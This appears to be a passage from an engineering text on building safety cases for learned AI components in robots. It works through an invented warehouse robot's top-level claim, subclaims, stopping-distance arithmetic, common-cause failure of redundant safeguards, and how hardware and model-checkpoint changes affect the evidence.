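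A comparison needs a reliable baseline. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that developers often compare AI systems with people or older machines that nobody formally certified. If warehouse staff seldom report being bumped by forklifts, the forklifts will look safer than they are, and a robot that logs every contact will look worse by comparison.

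An absolute limit avoids this problem at the site, although someone still has to justify the number. SORA's target for drones, for example, came from a comparison with crewed aviation. An absolute limit is more practical for a single warehouse, because a small fleet will have too few injuries for a useful comparison with forklifts.

### When learned software may decide to stop

The cases also differ on whether a learned component may perform a safety function, and much of the difference comes from speed. A warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second can stop in little more than a metre, so it can simply stop for anything its scanner detects, whether a person or a cardboard tube. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 27 metres, assuming a 0.7-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared. It can't brake hard for every plastic bag, so it has to recognise what is ahead,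 which at that distance calls for learned software.

Testing alone can't show that such software is safe enough. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated how many labelled images a direct test would need to show that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's. Their most favourable estimate was 1.5 trillion. Labelling that many by hand would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual output. Automatic labelling could cut the cost, but then someone would have to show that the labelling software was accurate.

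The warehouse robot doesn't need to take on this burden. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a presentation by Amazon's head of robotics safety, proposes that a mobile robot's perception software should detect at least 98 per cent of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios. This is a target for a design still in development. Software that met it could still miss the hazard in 1,000 of the scenarios. If it also missed 2 per cent of people in practice, and one person an hour crossed the robot's path, it would miss someone every 50 hours on average.

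In one of Negri's scenarios, the software does not recognise workers in yellow vests because they differ from its training data, although no component has failed. The claim below therefore applies the same rule as for industrial arms, which is that learned vision is allowed to slow the robot early but not to override the certified scanner.

### A claim for one warehouse robot

The following robot, site and values are invented, except where the text credits Negri. The robot, WR-1, is a wheeled base with an arm that takes boxes from shelves and carries them to packing stations. Its top-level claim reads:

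*WR-1, in configuration 6.2, moves the listed boxes in aisles 1 to 12 at the required rate, under the listed authority rules, and causes fewer than one injury needing medical treatment per million robot-hours.*

| Field | Value | Check |
|---|---|---|
| System and model versions | Configuration 6.2: checkpoint P-118, safety firmware 3.4 and 41 other files on a signed list | Compare the list's hash with the robot's |
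| Tasks | 90% cardboard boxes and 10% plastic tubs, 0.2 to 5 kg, nothing fragile or hazardous | Weekly stock report |
| Embodiment and tools | 300 kg base, 0.9 m arm, two-fingered gripper G2; arm folded while driving | Inspection and serial numbers |
| Operating domain | Dry, level concrete; 1,000 to 10,000 lux; at most 10 robots; trained adults on foot; speed up to 2.0 m/s | Light meter, speed log and site inspection |
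| Authority structure | Anyone may stop the robot. Only a shift lead standing beside it may restart it. Remote staff may assign tasks. Only the site engineer may install software. | Badge and command logs |
| Required capability | At least 98% of boxes placed without an unacceptable violation, at 60 boxes an hour or more | Site trials, then the task log |
| Acceptable risk | The injury limit above applies separately to pickers, cleaners and technicians. Running over anyone stops the fleet. | Injury and contact records |

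The speed range and lighting come from Negri's robot, which also works in an indoor warehouse shared with people. Negri's robot has no arm, so everything about the arm is an addition. Negri allows up to 40 robots in a zone. The limit here is smaller because of another of his scenarios, in which a fleet designed for 20 robots grows to 50 and each robot's response delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds.

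Negri also limits the robot to 1.0 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. WR-1 has the same limits, but to meet them it must start slowing well before a person is 2 metres away. Suppose it takes 0.15 seconds to react and then slows at 2 metres per second squared. Including the reaction time, it takes 0.65 seconds to slow from 2.0 to 1.0 metres per second. In that time the robot travels 1.05 metres, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.04 metres. Allowing 0.2 metres for measurement error, the robot has to start slowing when the person is 4.3 metres away, and the claim specifies 4.5 metres. If the robot waited until the person was 2 metres away, it would still be moving at over 1 metre per second when they met.

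The arm moves only while the base is parked and nobody is within 3.5 metres of it. That distance allows 0.9 metres for the arm's reach, 1.38 for the separation calculated earlier for an arm at full speed, 0.85 for a worker's outstretched arm and 0.2 for measurement error. These add up to 3.33 metres, which is rounded up to 3.5. If pickers pass every minute, the arm will keep pausing and the robot may miss its target of 60 boxes an hour. The firm should then close the aisle to pickers for part of the shift rather than shorten the distance.

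*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines the operating domain of a self-parking car in the same measurable way. Each condition has a unit and limits, so the car can check it while driving. A program also refined the limits using simulated drives. As printed, however, the resulting rules put a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour in light rain both inside and outside the domain. Someone has to review the limits a program proposes before those limits go into a claim.

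### Seven subclaims and what would defeat them

Ten of these robots working 5,000 hours a year each would accumulate 50,000 hours, so the risk limit allows one injury in 20 years for each group of workers. By the 3/n rule, the fleet would need 60 years without an injury to support that limit from its record alone. The support has to come from the subclaims instead:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main assumption | What would defeat it |
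|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour: P-118 places at least 98% of the listed boxes without an unacceptable violation. | 3,000 trials on site, with 30 failures | The trial boxes match the boxes that arrive each week | A week in which 30% of the items are plastic tubs |
| Physical limits: whatever the model outputs, the robot obeys the speed and distance limits. | 300 measured stops of the base and arm at full load, on every permitted floor surface | The floor is dry, and people walk at up to 1.6 m/s | A stop from 2.0 m/s that takes more than 1.3 m |
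| Fault containment: no single fault in the model, its computer or the network can raise the speed or prevent a stop. | 60 kinds of deliberate fault, 50 runs each | The safety controller shares only a battery with the model's computer, and the brakes clamp if the battery fails | A frozen model computer delays a stop |
| Cybersecurity: only people on the site's list can command the robot, and nobody can change its safety limits remotely. | Two weeks of attacks by hired testers who start with a stolen password | Nobody has copied the key that signs software | The robot accepts an unsigned command |
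| Recovery: after a stop, the robot stays still and holds its box until a shift lead has walked round it and released it. | 100 staged stops, some with a dummy under the base or the network down | Shift leads do walk round it, even on busy nights | The log shows a release while the lead's badge was in another aisle |
| Human interaction: anyone beside the robot can find and press a stop button within 2 seconds. | Timed trials with 60 people, including cleaners and agency staff | The people in the trials resemble those on shift | A worker tries to stop the robot and can't |
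| Deployment monitoring: if conditions leave the domain, the robot slows to 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds. | Tests with dim lights, dirty sensors and an eleventh robot | The robot measures every condition that matters | An incident outside the domain with no alarm beforehand |

The trials of P-118 produced 30 failures in 3,000 attempts, a rate of 1 per cent. Allowing for chance, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit is about 1.4 per cent, which is still below the permitted 2 per cent.

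The two-second limit for monitoring is also Negri's. A robot at full speed can travel almost 4 metres in that time, so monitoring can't protect someone who is already close, and the scanner and brakes have to do that instead.

An alarm also needs an owner. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying five things for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often the robot checks it, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who resolves the problem. For lighting, the entry could be:

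*P-118 needs at least 1,000 lux. A meter on the robot takes a reading every second. After three low readings in a row, the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second within 2 seconds, and the shift lead decides whether to close the aisle.*

Slow deterioration is harder to catch. Negri describes a scenario in which new lighting cuts the perception software's accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months. He proposes an investigation whenever a safety measure worsens by more than 5 per cent. If the firm applied that rule to accuracy, the error rate would rise from 1.8 to nearly 7 per cent before anyone investigated. The firm should instead set the threshold on the error rate, for example at a 50 per cent increase.

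### Why the safeguards' odds don't multiply

Suppose WR-1's model steers around people and a separate program slows the robot near them, and each misses one person in 1,000. Both use the front camera, so a smear on its lens can defeat them together, like the shared power supply behind the warehouse arm's safeguards. If p is each barrier's failure rate and a share β of its failures come from a common cause, then:

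P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With ten robots each meeting a person once an hour for 5,000 hours a year, the fleet has 50,000 encounters a year:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both barriers fail | Frequency in this fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 encounters | Once in 20 years |
| 1% | Once in about 91,000 | Once in about 2 years |
| 10% | Once in about 10,000 | 5 times a year |

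In the last row, the certified scanner would be the only protection left five times a year. Better software wouldn't help much, because even if it made each barrier's other failures ten times rarer, the camera problem would remain and both barriers would still fail together about once in 10,000 encounters. A second camera in a different place would be a better use of the money, as long as the same dust or passing robot doesn't block both cameras.

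Separately developed neural networks can also make the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to recognise small images, such as handwritten characters, and varied the networks' training data, design and starting values. Even the most different networks had an error correlation close to 0.60. If that figure applied to two barriers that each miss one person in 1,000, both would miss the same person about once in 1,700 encounters, or 30 times a year in this fleet. The figure may not carry over to rare failures in a warehouse, but it is a good reason not to assume that the barriers fail independently.

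Using different types of sensor data reduced the correlation more, though not enough to match the calculation for independent networks. In preliminary experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues also trained the networks to have no correlation on average, but this made the individual networks less accurate.

For software, even a figure of one failure in 1,000 can mislead, as it could for the drone that looks for power lines. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software failures are systematic, unlike the random failures of a worn part. If P-118 can't recognise a person carrying a large box, it will fail nearly every time it meets a worker whose job is to carry large boxes.

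Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes directly. They can list the sensors, power supply, computer, training data and maintenance crew behind each barrier, mark every item that appears more than once, and deliberately make each shared item fail. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a review of the research, found no published method that could identify common-cause failures in neural networks or defend against them.

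The firm can't simply multiply its confidence in the seven subclaims either. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each one. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. But it could be as high as 95 per cent if the subclaims are either all true or all false, or as low as 65 per cent if at most one can be false. The assessor needs to know what the doubts have in common. For example, recovery depends on the shift lead walking round the robot, and monitoring depends on the same person answering alarms, so one understaffed night could make both fail.

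### A new gripper and a new checkpoint

Suppose the warehouse replaces gripper G2 with a suction gripper 0.2 metres longer. Separately, suppose the supplier fine-tunes P-118 on a new box design, which means training it further on a small set of examples, and calls the result P-119. Each change has a different effect on the subclaims:

| Subclaim | Suction gripper | Checkpoint P-119 |
|---|---|---|
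| Model behaviour | Lapses, because every trial used the old fingers | Lapses, even for boxes that P-118 handled well |
| Physical limits | False for the arm; survives for the base after a brake check | Survives |
| Fault containment | Lapses for the arm, because a power cut may drop the box | Survives, after a rerun of the tests with extreme commands |
| Cybersecurity | Survives if the gripper has no network connection | Survives for logins; lapses for deceptive signs and hidden faults from training |
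| Recovery | Lapses, because the robot may not hold its box during a long stop | Survives |
| Human interaction | Survives if workers can still reach the buttons | Survives |
| Deployment monitoring | Lapses for grip sensors; survives for light and fleet size | Lapses for the model's own warnings; survives for light and fleet size |

The longer gripper raises the arm's required distance from 3.33 to 3.53 metres, 3 centimetres more than the 3.5 metres in the claim. The old stop test results would still look acceptable, but the subclaim about the arm would be false. The firm could increase the distance to 3.7 metres and repeat the tests, but the robot would then pause more often for people passing by.

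The new checkpoint affects fewer subclaims because the speed and distance limits are in the safety controller. P-119 still needs 3,000 new trials. One robot can complete them in 50 hours at 60 boxes an hour, so skipping them would save little time.

Neither robot may work under the original claim, which names G2 and P-118. WR-1 with the new gripper could still carry boxes as a cart if its arm is locked and folded and the gripper doesn't stick out beyond the base. Workers would load it by hand, so the firm would need a short new claim that the base can't move while someone is loading it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives specified pick-and-place work in a warehouse as an example of T3 on its scale. The temporary cart would be closer to T1, which requires continuous supervision.

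The site engineer can reinstall checkpoint P-118, whose evidence is still valid, and return the robot to full work that day. Meanwhile, P-119 can run without controlling anything, so engineers can compare its proposed movements with P-118's. The comparison would catch a plan to reach for the wrong shelf but not a weak grip, because P-119 never controls the robot's grip on a box.

Going back is possible only because WR-1 stores its checkpoint on board and does not accept automatic updates. If P-118 had run in the cloud, its provider could have shut it down, as Google did with ER 1.6.

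### Arguing for the target and the effort separately

Some safety engineers propose combining a risk target with the "as low as reasonably practicable" criterion and arguing for each in a separate branch. For WR-1, one branch would claim, at a stated level of confidence, that the robot meets its injury limit. The other would claim that the firm has taken every further safety measure whose cost is reasonable.

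The branches need different evidence. If engineers study the 30 failures of P-118, retrain the model and run the same 3,000 boxes again, a better score shows that they tried to improve the model. It is weak evidence that the robot meets the target, because they chose their changes with those boxes in mind, so they need to test that on new boxes. The firm also has to choose the confidence level in advance. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that raising it from 95 to 99.99 per cent roughly triples the number of failure-free trials required.

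For the branch on effort, nobody knows in advance how many training images or design changes are enough, so the firm can watch for diminishing returns. Suppose each round of extra training data costs £20,000, and unsafe placements per 10,000 boxes fall from 40 to 22, then 15, then 14. The last round prevented only one more unsafe placement per 10,000 boxes, so the firm can reasonably stop and record why. If a £300 bumper would prevent more injuries than another round of training, the firm should buy the bumper.

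Requiring both branches closes the gap that each test left in the drone case. The firm still has to fit a cheap bumper even if the robot already meets the injury limit, and it can't deploy a robot that exceeds the limit, however much it has spent on safety.

The proposal leaves open what the target should be based on. If the firm bases it on the forklifts, the limit is one injury per 100,000 hours and the same robot passes. Both numbers fit the same branch, so supporters of absolute and comparative tests would still disagree about which to use. Koopman's concerns about who bears the risk also remain, unless the firm adds limits for each group and a list of forbidden acts, as in WR-1's claim.

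The two branches help with learned safety functions. Suppose the best available person detector still misses one person in 50. It would satisfy the branch on effort, but the robot couldn't meet its injury limit by relying on that detector alone, so it still needs the certified scanner.
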